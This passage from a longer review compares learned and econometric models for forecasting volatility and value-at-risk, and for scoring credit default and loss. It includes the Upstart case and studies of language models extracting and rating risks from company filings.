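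ARFIMA's results look too good because its squared error is the same a month ahead as a day ahead. Forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they are, as HAR's do. For February to April 2020, in a version of the test that trains on the latest ten years, ARFIMA's error was smaller a month ahead (0.78) than a day ahead (1.00). A model given only past volatility could not have predicted in mid-February that markets would crash in March. Later data may have leaked into the longer forecasts, although Kilic describes safeguards against this. On the same 40 shares, Brini found ARFIMA about 10% worse than a version of HAR at 22 days.

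Markov-switching HAR's lead also needs replication. Its one-day squared error was 45% lower than HAR's, whereas no model in Brini's study cut that error by more than 3%. Brini did not test a Markov-switching model, however. The finding that learned models only match HAR is safer because it does not depend on either of these two results.

Brini's study compares nine foundation models, used without retraining, with eight econometric models on the 40 shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The main benchmark is Log-HAR, which applies HAR to the logarithm of volatility. The study scores forecasts with QLIKE, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and averages the scores so that every asset counts equally.

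Only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest foundation model, beat Log-HAR at every horizon. Its forecast loss was 1.6% lower one day ahead, 1.1% lower at five days and 1.2% lower at 22 days. TimesFM and Sundial matched Log-HAR one day ahead but were 6% to 18% worse at the longer horizons. The worst of the nine, Lag-Llama, had a 54% higher loss than Log-HAR one day ahead, so choosing a poor foundation model can worsen forecasts far more than choosing the best one improves them.

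TTM's lead is worth little money. Brini calculates that an investor who adjusts holdings to keep volatility constant would gain about two basis points (0.02% of wealth) a year by switching from Log-HAR to TTM, before trading costs. A perfect forecast would be worth 46 basis points. With trading costs included, TTM's gain in the one-day test rises to about 21 basis points, mainly because its forecasts change less from day to day, which means less trading.

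### Monthly forecasts for thousands of companies

Zhang and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of learned models. They tested ReSGA on monthly US share returns from 2014 to 2023 against ten other models that use the same company characteristics and two econometric models, GARCH and GAS. GAS updates its VaR and ES forecasts directly from each new return. The table shows the average FZ0 loss, a joint penalty for VaR and ES forecasts, at the 5% level. The last column shows the share of stocks whose ES forecasts passed a statistical accuracy test. About 95% should pass if all the forecasts are correct.

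| Model | All shares | Largest fifth of companies | Small companies (1st to 20th percentile) | ES forecasts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSGA | 3.279 | 2.808 | 3.404 | 82.9% |
| Plain neural network | 3.332 | 2.877 | 3.438 | 60.0% |
| Linear model | 3.344 | 2.843 | 3.464 | 70.1% |
| GAS | 4.346 | 3.021 | 5.584 | 82.8% |
| GARCH | 4.712 | 2.919 | 6.625 | 72.0% |

ReSGA scored about 1.43 better than GARCH. If returns were normally distributed, a forecaster who always understated volatility by about 51% would score worse than one who got it right by the same amount. For the largest companies the gap is only 0.11, equivalent to understating volatility by about 20%. Most of ReSGA's lead therefore comes from smaller companies, where GARCH forecast very poorly. One likely reason is that young companies have too few monthly returns to fit GARCH well.

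The linear model, which uses the same 153 inputs as ReSGA, achieves about 95% of ReSGA's improvement over GARCH. The remaining gap of 0.065 still matters because it is equivalent to understating volatility by about 16%.

The learned models compare less favourably on the ES test. GAS passed it about as often as ReSGA, despite a much worse average loss, and the plain neural network passed it for fewer shares than the linear model. A learned model can therefore rank well on average and still give unreliable ES figures for individual shares.

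### Does the gain come from the data or from the flexible model?

Zhang and colleagues retrained their models on random fractions of the data. With 1% of it, roughly 20,000 observations, the plain neural network's loss rose to 4.475, worse than GAS. ReSGA's rose to 3.494, worse than the linear model with all the data. Making the networks larger helped much less than adding data. ReSGA did best with about a million parameters and slightly worse with ten million, while the plain network did clearly worse with ten million than with a thousand.

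The market-index results fit this pattern. Kilic's models had one series of about 7,500 days, and extra inputs such as the VIX (a volatility index derived from option prices), interest rates, news sentiment and measures of geopolitical risk did not make up for the lack of history. The LSTM's one-day squared error fell from 0.103 to 0.086, but HAR's also fell to 0.086, and the feedforward network's rose from 0.093 to 0.127. With a training history going back to 1996, the lowest error among the ten models did not improve at any horizon or on any measure.

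Brini also trained three learned models on 1,000 days of each asset's own volatility. Boosted trees were less accurate than Log-HAR on all 50 assets at every horizon, and an LSTM was more accurate than Log-HAR on only five assets one day ahead. TTM is also a small neural network, but it was first trained on many other series, and Brini thinks this probably explains its advantage.

The pretraining data also has to be relevant. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested foundation models on 34 years of daily share returns from 94 countries and regions. The study bears on risk only indirectly, because the models forecast the next day's return rather than the size of a possible loss. Returns are much harder to predict than volatility, because one day's return contains almost no information about the next.

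The foundation model Chronos, used without retraining and with 21 days of history, had squared errors about 24% larger than a naive baseline. The errors of CatBoost's boosted trees were within 0.3% of the baseline's. Rahimikia and colleagues also trained Chronos from scratch on financial data only. With 512 days of history, a trading strategy based on this version's forecasts had a Sharpe ratio (average return per unit of risk) of 5.42, compared with 2.92 for the public version and 6.39 for CatBoost. A version of TimesFM trained on global returns and company characteristics had a ratio of 7.62. These ratios ignore trading costs, and every strategy in the cost tables lost money at the highest assumed cost, 0.4%.

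### How much depends on the benchmark

Whether a learned model forecasts better depends on which conventional model it is compared with. For Kilic's 40 shares, the same learned forecasts beat HAR in many cases but never beat the best econometric model. That comparison favours the econometric models, because Kilic picked the best one for each share after seeing the results. This hardly matters at the one-day horizon, where Markov-switching HAR was the best model for nearly every share.

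GARCH is a weak benchmark in the ReSGA study because it uses one return per month, while the 153 characteristics include measures of recent volatility. An econometric model that used those measures would be a fairer benchmark, and the linear model is the closest to that in the study.

Some studies disagree for reasons other than a weak benchmark. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, by Christensen and colleagues, found that neural networks with the same three inputs as HAR had about 5% lower squared error than HAR one day ahead. Brini copied the design of their feedforward network and found that both it and the LSTM did 15% to 23% worse than Log-HAR. Brini also found that neither shorter training histories nor shorter training runs fully explained the disagreement. The two studies also differ in assets, years and whether the network learns to predict variance or the logarithm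 of volatility, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences is responsible.

### What the penalty rewards

The ranking also depends on how errors are penalized. In Brini's study, the larger of two Chronos-Bolt models had a squared error 1.3% lower than Log-HAR's one day ahead and 4.3% lower 22 days ahead, but its QLIKE loss was 6.5% and 18% higher, respectively.

Suppose tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Squared error is lowest for a forecast of 2%, which corresponds to a variance of 4. But the average variance is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, and Brini computes QLIKE on variances, so the best forecast under QLIKE is about 2.24%. A model that predicts average volatility perfectly will therefore be too low by that measure. Chronos-Bolt has a further disadvantage because Brini had to estimate its average forecast from nine percentiles between the 10th and the 90th, which leaves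 out the extreme values that pull the average up.

All 17 models forecast too little variance, with actual variance exceeding the forecast by 3% to 72% on average, depending on the model and horizon. When Brini rescaled each model's forecasts by its own past shortfall, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR one day or five days ahead, though it still led at 22 days.

A steady shortfall of this kind does less harm to VaR than to QLIKE. In filtered historical simulation, if every volatility forecast is 20% too low, dividing past returns by their forecasts makes past shocks look 25% larger, which cancels the error in tomorrow's forecast. Only errors that change from day to day affect the VaR.

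This may be one reason why Kilic's VaR results are much closer together than the squared errors of the volatility forecasts. Markov-switching HAR had about half of HAR's squared error, but over some 5,000 test days it had about 50 exceptions, only slightly fewer than HAR's 64. When Kilic trained the ten models on only the latest ten years of data, all of them had exceptions on 1.35% to 1.48% of days and failed the statistical tests of a 99% VaR, even those with better volatility forecasts.

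The learned models did no better when VaR and ES were scored together. In the ten-year version, plain HAR had a significantly lower FZ0 loss than all five learned models one day ahead, and Markov-switching HAR beat all nine other models. At 22 days, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Calm and crisis in the test period

Learned models can forecast well in ordinary years but fall behind older models in a crisis. In Kilic's ten-year version, the LSTM's one-day squared error was 10% below HAR's from June 2021 to December 2024, when inflation and interest rates rose. From February to April 2020, the LSTM's error was 71% above HAR's, and that of boosted trees was 89% above. The feedforward network roughly matched HAR in both periods, so not all learned models have this weakness.

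The training window probably contributed, because for 2020 it covered only 2010 to 2019 and left out the 2008 financial crisis. When Kilic gave the models the extra predictors and data going back to 1996, the LSTM had the lowest one-day error of all ten models during the pandemic, by a small margin. That result rests on about 60 trading days from a single event.

Crises also change the ranking of conventional models. Before March 2020, the best one-day model in Brini's study was one of several HAR versions that add measures of price jumps and other intraday movements. One that adds jumps had a QLIKE loss of 0.199, compared with 0.205 for Log-HAR. From March 2020 onwards, its loss was 0.231 and Log-HAR's was 0.192. At 22 days, TTM was slightly less accurate than Log-HAR in the earlier period and more accurate in the later one. A study that ended in February 2020 would have favoured different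 models, although the earlier period lasted little more than a year for the shares.

The ReSGA averages cover ten years, and markets fell sharply in only a few months of that period. The averages are therefore mainly evidence of how well the model ranks individual companies by risk and estimates the size of that risk in ordinary markets. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a crash.

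### What a fair comparison needs

The learned and statistical models should have the same information, including the same histories and predictors. The test should also include a simple linear model with all the learned model's inputs, to separate the value of the data from the value of the learned model's flexibility. Researchers should choose several strong econometric models before they see the results and re-estimate them as often as a bank would.

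Forecasts should be scored on measures that match their use. For a trading book, these are the joint VaR and ES loss, the number of exceptions and whether they cluster, as well as volatility error. Small differences in the exception count mean little, even over long periods. HAR had 64 exceptions in 5,000 days, 28% more than the expected 50, yet Kilic's test of the count alone could not reject the model.

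Foundation models may have been pretrained on data from the test period, so Brini compared each model's results before and after the date its developers last updated its parameters. TTM's loss was 2.0% below Log-HAR's before that date and 0.5% above it in the 250 trading days afterwards. The change relative to four other econometric models, which cannot have been trained on future data, was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign of leaked data, but it also leaves little clean evidence for TTM's small lead.

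Studies should report crisis results separately and state the number of crises as well as the number of days. Testing a model in another market adds some evidence. Zhang and colleagues applied the US-trained ReSGA without changes to China, Japan, the UK, Australia and Canada, and report reliable VaR and ES forecasts in all five.

A firm can combine models instead of choosing one. In Brini's study, TTM and Log-HAR made different errors, and a simple average of their forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from the best model for at least 98% of the assets at every horizon.

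## How do learned models judge borrowers, and what breaks when the economy turns?

Lenders have a large stock of past losses to learn from, which market-risk teams lack. Learned models trained on these records rank borrowers by risk slightly better than the statistical scorecards that banks have used for decades, and some of that advantage has carried over to later years. Their estimates of how likely each borrower is to default hold up less well. In a downturn, default rates can double for nearly everyone at once, so a model that still ranks borrowers correctly may forecast only half the losses that occur.

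### From loan records to a probability of default

Default models commonly define default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within 12 months of taking out the loan. Each past loan is labeled 1 if it defaulted and 0 if it didn't, and the model learns to predict that label from what the lender knew on the day of the application, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The model can't use anything recorded later, because a collection call in month five would reveal that the borrower had fallen behind. Lenders also have to wait a year to label each loan. A lender that rebuilds its model in mid-2021 can train only on loans made by mid-2020, so its newest labels reflect repayment during an unusual pandemic year.

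Logistic regression, the conventional model, became the industry's default choice by the 1990s. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) attributes this to its probabilities, its readable coefficients and its acceptance by regulators. The model adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. With invented weights:

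log-odds = −4.5 + 0.6 · (missed payments in the past year) + 0.015 · (percentage of card limits in use)

A borrower with two missed payments and half of the card limits in use has log-odds of default of −2.55, or a 7.2% probability of default. In practice, developers first sort each input into bands and replace each band with its "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of the percentage of good borrowers who fall in the band divided by the percentage of defaulters who do. If 80% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters had no missed payments, that band's value is ln(80/40), or 0.69. Banding lets a linear formula fit a curved relationship, but a person has to choose the bands and any interactions between inputs.

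Boosted trees learn during training how borrower traits interact, so heavy card use can count for more in someone with a one-year credit history than in someone with twenty years. But a model made of hundreds of trees has no short table of coefficients to show a regulator.

The trees' total is also a log-odds score, s, and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into a probability. These raw probabilities are often wrong on average, so developers use loans left out of training to fit a conversion from scores to observed default rates. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If loans with a raw probability of 4% defaulted 5% of the time, the conversion changes 4% to 5%.

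### Why loss given default is harder to learn

A lender can learn loss given default (LGD) only from loans that defaulted, so it has far fewer examples than for probability of default (PD). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods on 14 PD datasets with 1,000 to 532,428 loans each. Its seven LGD datasets have 594 to 58,862 loans each.

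Losses on defaulted loans also cluster at the extremes. *Loss Given Default Prediction Under Measurement-Induced Mixture Distributions* (2025) describes concentrations at 0% and 100%. Some borrowers catch up or have enough collateral to cover the debt, and others repay nothing more. A model trained on squared error often forecasts a loss in the middle, which few loans produce.

Many lenders forecast the loss on an account in two stages, first estimating the chance of a write-off and then the size of the loss if one happens. If an account has a 40% chance of a write-off and would then lose 80%, the lender multiplies the two to get a forecast of 32%. This is the right average for pricing a large pool of loans, although each such account loses either nothing or 80%. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (2026) found that this product failed to reproduce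 the many zero losses in the data, and that a modified version that can forecast exactly zero matched the observed losses best.

Recovery can take years. If a borrower owes $10,000 and the lender collects $6,000 three years later, a 10% discount rate makes that money worth about $4,500 at the date of default, so the LGD is 55%, not 40%. A model trained only on closed cases learns mostly from debts that borrowers settled quickly. If the lender waits until every case closes, the model learns from defaults that happened under older house prices and collection policies. In the credit card study, interventions that gave distressed borrowers more time to recover lowered the average loss.

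Learned models improve predictions of LGD more than predictions of PD. In the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, 49%, and TabPFN-3, the best method, 54%. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. It takes a lender's past loans and their outcomes as input and predicts new cases without changing its parameters.

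### Ranking and calibration

Lenders usually compare PD models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Because AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, doubling every forecast PD leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, with a PD of 3% and an LGD of 60%. The expected loss is $1.8 million. If a recession raises the PD to 6% and the LGD to 70%, the expected loss becomes $4.2 million. The model's ranking of the borrowers can stay the same, in which case the AUC would hardly move. But a lender that charged a margin of 3% a year to cover losses and profit would go from a gain of $1.2 million to a loss of $1.2 million.

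This kind of error is easy to detect once the outcomes are known. The lender expected 300 defaults and got 600. If defaults were independent, the count would typically vary by only about 17. But no loan can be 90 days late until about four months after the lender makes it, and by then the lender has made four more months of loans at the wrong price.

A model can be miscalibrated even when the economy is stable. TabPFN-3 had the highest AUC in the PD benchmark, but it understated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. CatBoost overstated it by 1.3 points, and logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. These errors are modest compared with the average default rate of about 22% across the datasets, and a conversion step can correct them. Baesens and colleagues point out that such a bias matters less for deciding whom to approve than for an internal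 rating model used in risk management.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) measured how credit-risk models perform when default rates change. They trained logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and boosted trees on 134,804 loans that the US online lender LendingClub made in 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted. They then tested the models on 293,057 loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted.

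The ranking was stable by a criterion set in advance, a fall in AUC of less than 0.02. Models trained on 2016 loans were not much better on the same test loans. The predicted probabilities of default (PDs) were too low, but adding one constant to every log-odds score largely corrected them. A constant of about 0.5, roughly what this change in default rates requires, raises a 10% PD to 15% and a 30% PD to 41%.

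That repair used the 2016 outcomes, which no lender had when it made the loans. The evidence for a stable ranking is also limited, because the tests could have missed a subtle change in who defaults. When the researchers altered some of the labels to imitate such a change, the tests detected only the larger alterations.

### How much learned models gain over scorecards

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, ran one of the cleaner comparisons, for the nonprofit FinRegLab with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees on the same US credit bureau data for accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, and tested them on months held out of training. For a simulated lender that approves everyone whose predicted risk is under 3%, boosted trees raised approvals from 65.2% to 67.7% of applicants and approved at least 9% fewer eventual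 defaulters. At looser cut-offs, approvals rose less or fell, but the reduction in approved defaulters was larger.

Adding bank account data to logistic regression raised the AUC by only 0.003, compared with 0.018 for switching to boosted trees. Most of the gain came from the flexible model, unlike in the market-risk studies, where most of it came from richer data. However, the sample contains few people with little credit history, for whom bank data should help most.

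Tests on later borrowers show smaller gains. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that treats each borrower's credit history as a curve over time, and compares it with boosted trees and logistic regression. On data from after the training period, the model's lead was statistically significant over logistic regression but not over boosted trees. All three models did somewhat worse on this later data than on data from the training period.

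| Test data | Logistic regression AUC | Boosted trees AUC | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bureau data, held-out months of 2018–2019 | 0.865 | 0.883 | not tested |
| 14 PD datasets, random splits | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |
| Borrowers from a later period | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.890 (credit history as a curve) |

The rows cover different borrowers, so they don't prove that gains shrink with time. The gap in the middle row probably overstates what a bank would gain, because its logistic regressions used standardized inputs without the careful banding of an industry scorecard.

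Boosted trees also lose their advantage when defaults are scarce. Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six datasets until only 0.25% of the remaining loans had defaulted. CatBoost's AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.683, just below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 still reached 0.718. This matters for loans to large companies or governments, where a bank may see only a few defaults in a decade.

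### Does the ranking survive a crisis?

Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, trained models on US mortgages from one two-year period between 2016 and 2024 and tested them on the other periods. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.005 to 0.015 AUC. Breeden, who works for Deep Future Analytics, says the gap is small because the data contain few variables, and those already have a simple relationship with default.

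He also found that models with no adjustment for economic conditions ranked borrowers much less accurately in 2020 and 2021, with an AUC about 0.14 lower than models with one. The adjustment estimates how default risk varies with a loan's age and the calendar month, then holds those two effects fixed so that the model learns only the differences between borrowers.

This may overstate how badly the ordinary models sorted borrowers. Breeden attributes the improvement to cleaner training, but it also appeared in models trained entirely on loans from before the pandemic. The tests gave the adjusted models the actual effect of each month, which no lender could have known in advance. If the tests also pooled months, the adjusted models got credit for predicting when defaults would happen as well as who would default.

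A lender whose model has drifted can recalibrate it, which keeps the ranking of borrowers and changes only their predicted default probabilities, or retrain it, which can change both. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) simulated these choices on 1.35 million LendingClub loans, scoring each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Updating the model only when there were signs of drift gave steadier results than retraining every year. It also cost about 73% less, with a modest loss in AUC, assuming that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. The simulation recalibrated each year's model on the previous year's outcomes, but LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, so a real lender would not yet have known many of those outcomes.

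### Lenders see outcomes only for the loans they made

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. None of the 180,903 applications from people with credit scores below 660 became a loan, so these data can't show how many of those people would have defaulted.

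A model will still produce a PD for such an applicant, but without evidence to support it. Suppose the PD is 20% at a score of 660, the lowest in the training data, and the log-odds of default rise by 0.01 for each point the score drops. Logistic regression extends this trend and gives a PD of 31% at a score of 600. Boosted trees give 20%, because they put every score below 660 in the same group as 660.

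Rejections can also bias a model's predictions for types of applicants that appear in its training data. Say 1,000 people with recent missed payments apply, and a loan officer approves the 100 who have large savings, which the data do not record. If five of them default, the model learns a PD of 5% for everyone with recent missed payments, although the other 900 might have defaulted at 20%. If the lender then uses that model to automate approvals, it will lend to people the officer would have refused.

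The lender's decisions also determine what its next model can learn. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant and the lender observes only one outcome. Nothing in the resulting data would lead the lender to reconsider the applicants it rejects.

Some lenders guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) labels rejected applicants with a simple logistic model and keeps only those with the most extreme scores. It adds more presumed defaulters than presumed good borrowers, then trains a different kind of model on the enlarged data. The labels are still guesses from a model trained on accepted loans. To get direct evidence, a lender has to approve a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and bear the losses.

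The problem affects the evidence on learned models too. Zhao and Cochran simulated approvals for people who had all opened an account, so the 2.5-point gain in approvals they found applies to borrowers whom some lender had already accepted. The problem also gets worse in a downturn, because lenders tighten their standards and stop collecting outcomes on risky borrowers when those outcomes are changing fastest.

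### The pandemic broke the link between unemployment and default

During the recession of 2008 and 2009, US mortgage delinquencies rose almost in step with unemployment. In 2020 unemployment jumped, but delinquencies fell. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021), in *Why is the Default Rate So Low*, attribute this to government support. Most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had lost in wages, whereas benefits in a typical recession replace about 40% of lost wages. Many borrowers could also pause their payments (forbearance). A default model trained on 2008 with unemployment as an input would have forecast a large rise in defaults that did not happen.

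The records themselves changed meaning because the relief law required lenders to report a loan in forbearance as "current" if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began. When Dettling and Lambie-Hanson counted borrowers who were either late or in forbearance, the share again followed unemployment closely. In their comparison of counties, an unemployment rate 4.5 percentage points higher went with a 1.7-point higher share of mortgage borrowers not making normal payments, while more generous income support went with a lower share. Other differences between counties could partly explain these correlations.

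Conventional credit scores rose as a result. A New York Fed analysis found an average rise of 14 points for homeowners who paused their mortgage payments and seven points for those who did not (Insurance Journal, *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid*, 2021). In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) found the largest gains among the lowest scores. They warned in April 2021 that the gains would probably reverse once support ended. A learned model that uses the same credit bureau files has the same distortion in its inputs and labels.

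During the pandemic, many lenders replaced their own models with simple cut-offs on a credit bureau score. Breeden reports that many model developers later left out the data from 2020 and 2021, which discards the most severe recent stress, while others included it unchanged, which teaches a model that weak borrowers rarely default.

### Upstart in 2021 and 2022

Upstart is a US company whose learned model assesses applicants for loans from partner banks. The shareholder letter in its *2021 Annual Report* described a turn in the economy as a chance for its models to learn. S&P Global (2022) reported that the Wedbush analyst David Chiaverini downgraded the company's shares in March 2022. Bundles of 2021 loans that investors had bought seemed to be deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020, and Chiaverini noted that the model had never been through a true recession.

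Girouard (2022), in *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*, gave the company's account that August. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, wrote that stimulus payments had lowered default rates for most kinds of loan in 2020, and that the end of stimulus in late 2021 had raised them sharply. Every quarterly batch of the lower-risk loans that banks kept was still on course to meet its target return. Of the batches sold to institutional investors, which were mostly loans to riskier borrowers, 12 were on course to beat the target and five to miss it. (The period named has only 16 quarters, so one of these counts may be off.)

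This pattern can appear even if the model ranked borrowers well. A uniform rise in log-odds adds more percentage points to a high PD than to a low one, so the largest losses would appear among the riskiest borrowers. Errors in different batches can also offset each other. Upstart expected a gross return of 9.8% a year across all batches, against a target of about 8%, partly because loans made before the stimulus did better than forecast. An investor who bought only the weak batches would not get that average return.

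Girouard's evidence for the ranking was a table of almost two million loans, in which default rates rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade but varied little with the FICO score, the most widely used US credit score. Upstart claimed five times more precision than FICO. But the table covers only loans that Upstart's model approved, so it includes people with low FICO scores only if their other information looked good. This makes FICO appear less useful than it would be among all applicants.

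Investors and lenders cut back, and Upstart reported that its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2022 fell 52% from a year earlier to $147 million. The company laid off 365 people, about a fifth of its staff. The fall in revenue is a poor measure of the model's error, because rapidly rising interest rates also made lenders cautious.

### Did conventional scores do better?

Conventional scores missed the same turn. *The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes scores rising considerably in 2020 and 2021 and credit card delinquencies rising from the end of 2021. Conventional scores did not rank borrowers better either. The working paper *Credit Scores* compares a widely used score with a learned model of default and finds that the score misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The Upstart episode is therefore weak evidence that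 learned models are worse than scorecards in a downturn, and better evidence that ranking borrowers more accurately gives little protection against a change in the overall default rate.

How lenders used the scores mattered. Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of credit applications among low-scoring borrowers fell sharply early in the pandemic, even as their scores improved. Lenders were overriding the scores. Upstart had less opportunity to do this, since 82% of its personal loans in late 2022 involved no human at any stage, according to Upstart (2023). When a model sets prices automatically, a PD that is too low directly lowers the interest rate.

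Girouard wrote in 2022 that it was unrealistic to expect the model to predict major economic events reliably. Upstart instead set it to assume two years of economic slowdown. The company then built the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much conditions such as inflation and unemployment are raising or lowering loan losses. It made calibration and accuracy its first priority for 2023, and its annual report for that year distinguishes between the two. It also sought long-term funding commitments to keep nervous investors from withdrawing as quickly.

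Upstart's annual report for 2024 describes a backtest reaching back to 2022, in which the company's newer tools would have avoided some of that period's problems. Upstart built those tools after seeing the problems, so the backtest gives little indication of how they would handle a different kind of downturn.

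## Can a language model identify a firm's risks, rate them and propose remedies?

Language models can extract the risks a firm discloses in its reports and attach a quotation to each. Their ratings of those risks are much less dependable, because changing the model or the rating scale often changes the rating. There is hardly any evidence on whether the remedies the models draft reduce losses.

### From documents to a draft remedy

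Suppose a bank has lent to a German pump maker with sales of €200 million and an operating profit of €16 million a year. The company owes $55 million, due in two years, and its US customers pay it $15 million a year. It buys 70% of its metal castings from one foundry.

The bank's system first searches the company's annual report, recent news and the bank's loan file for relevant passages. A language model reads them and lists the risks, with a supporting quotation for each. The system then assigns each risk to a category from a fixed list, because otherwise one report's "exchange-rate exposure" and another's "currency fluctuation" would count as different risks. The pump maker gets two entries, currency risk and supplier concentration.

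The next step is to rate the risk's likelihood and severity. The $55 million debt costs €50 million to repay at $1.10 per euro and €55 million at $1.00. Two years of US sales bring in $30 million, so the company has to buy only $25 million, which would cost an extra €2.3 million if the euro fell to $1.00. Assuming a yearly exchange-rate volatility of 8% and a normal distribution, the euro has about a 12% chance of being at or below $1.00 in a year.

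If the foundry stopped for three months and the company's sales fell 70% in that time, the company would lose €35 million of sales and about €10.5 million of profit, assuming each euro of sales contributes 30 cents. Price histories don't show how likely such a stoppage is, so the language model has to judge that from the text.

Finally, the model drafts remedies. For the debt, it might suggest a forward contract, which sets in advance the exchange rate at which the company will buy $25 million on the repayment date. For the foundry, it might suggest a second supplier, a larger stock of castings or insurance against interruptions. The bank could also ask for more collateral or limit further lending.

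### How well models extract risks from annual reports

*Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the first step, identifying risks, applied to the 2024 annual reports of S&P 500 companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, extracted risks and quotations from the reports. A smaller model matched each quotation to the closest of 140 categories, even when none fit, so a language model then graded each match from 1 to 5. Of 16,615 matches, 32% scored 1 or 2, and the system kept only the 64% that scored 4 or 5.

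Those grades were not based on human labels. As an indirect test, the researchers compared companies' risk profiles and found that pairs in the same broad industry were 63% more similar than other pairs. The labels therefore carry information, but this test does not show which risks the system missed. Every bank has interest-rate risk and credit risk, yet the system assigned the interest-rate label to only ten of the 12 banks in the sample and the credit label to only six. It may have put some of the missing cases in related categories.

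*AWARE-FX* (Wang, 2026) uses a human answer key, written by only one researcher, for 300 passages about hedging from the annual reports of Hong Kong companies. The table compares a set of word rules, which recognize negations such as "does not use", with Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025. The F1 score combines the share of flagged passages that are flagged correctly with the share of passages that should be flagged that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

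| Evidence in the passage | Word rules, F1 | Qwen3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any hedging | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Currency derivatives | 0.607 | 0.791 |
| Interest-rate derivatives | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Commodity derivatives | 0.780 | 0.952 |
| Foreign-currency debt used as a hedge | 0.880 | 0.148 |

The last row matters for the pump maker because a dollar loan can be a risk or can offset dollar income. A model that misses the offset would treat all $55 million as exposed and put the cost of a weaker euro at €5 million, or 31% of a year's operating profit. The correct figure is €2.3 million, or 14%.

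Only 25 of the 300 passages showed debt used as a hedge, and the passages had been selected with similar word rules, which may have favoured the rules. The result is also weak evidence about today's strongest models, which are far larger than Qwen3-8B.

### Ratings depend on the model and the scale

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked models from seven developers to score 1,946 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from 2024. All seven got the same text, definitions and scales for 13 measures, including climate risk and political risk. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, where 1 would mean they ranked the calls identically. It reached 0.85 for sentiment. Only about a third of the variation in a typical score came from differences between calls that the models agreed on.

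The models from Anthropic and Alibaba gave a political-risk score of exactly zero to more than 99% of calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. In one call, the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models both mentioned the tariffs, but OpenAI's scored the political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's scored it at 0. Quoting the source does not prevent this kind of disagreement, because both models had found the right passage.

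The models' stated confidence did not help either. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation between them was slightly lower, at 0.48.

These were inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers and from 0.37 to 0.61 for a simple count of specific details, and stayed above 0.9 for sentiment. They did not repeat the test for climate or political risk.

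The average of all seven original models ranked calls reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but its score levels were reliable on only five. Such an average is therefore safer for a bank that reviews the riskiest tenth of its borrowers than for one that acts whenever a score passes 0.7.

A model's rating also depends on the scale it is given. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five 2026 models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers, moved about 20% of texts into a different category of low, middle or high. A detailed scoring guide did not reduce the problem, but more reasoning effort did for some models. None of the texts were financial, so the 20% may not carry over to risk ratings, though there is no obvious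 reason why a five-point scale would be more reliable in finance.

A bank can avoid part of this by defining severity in money. If "severe" means a loss above 25% of annual operating profit, ordinary code can use the €2.3 million to rate the pump maker's currency risk. Estimating the likelihood of a stoppage at the foundry still requires judgement.

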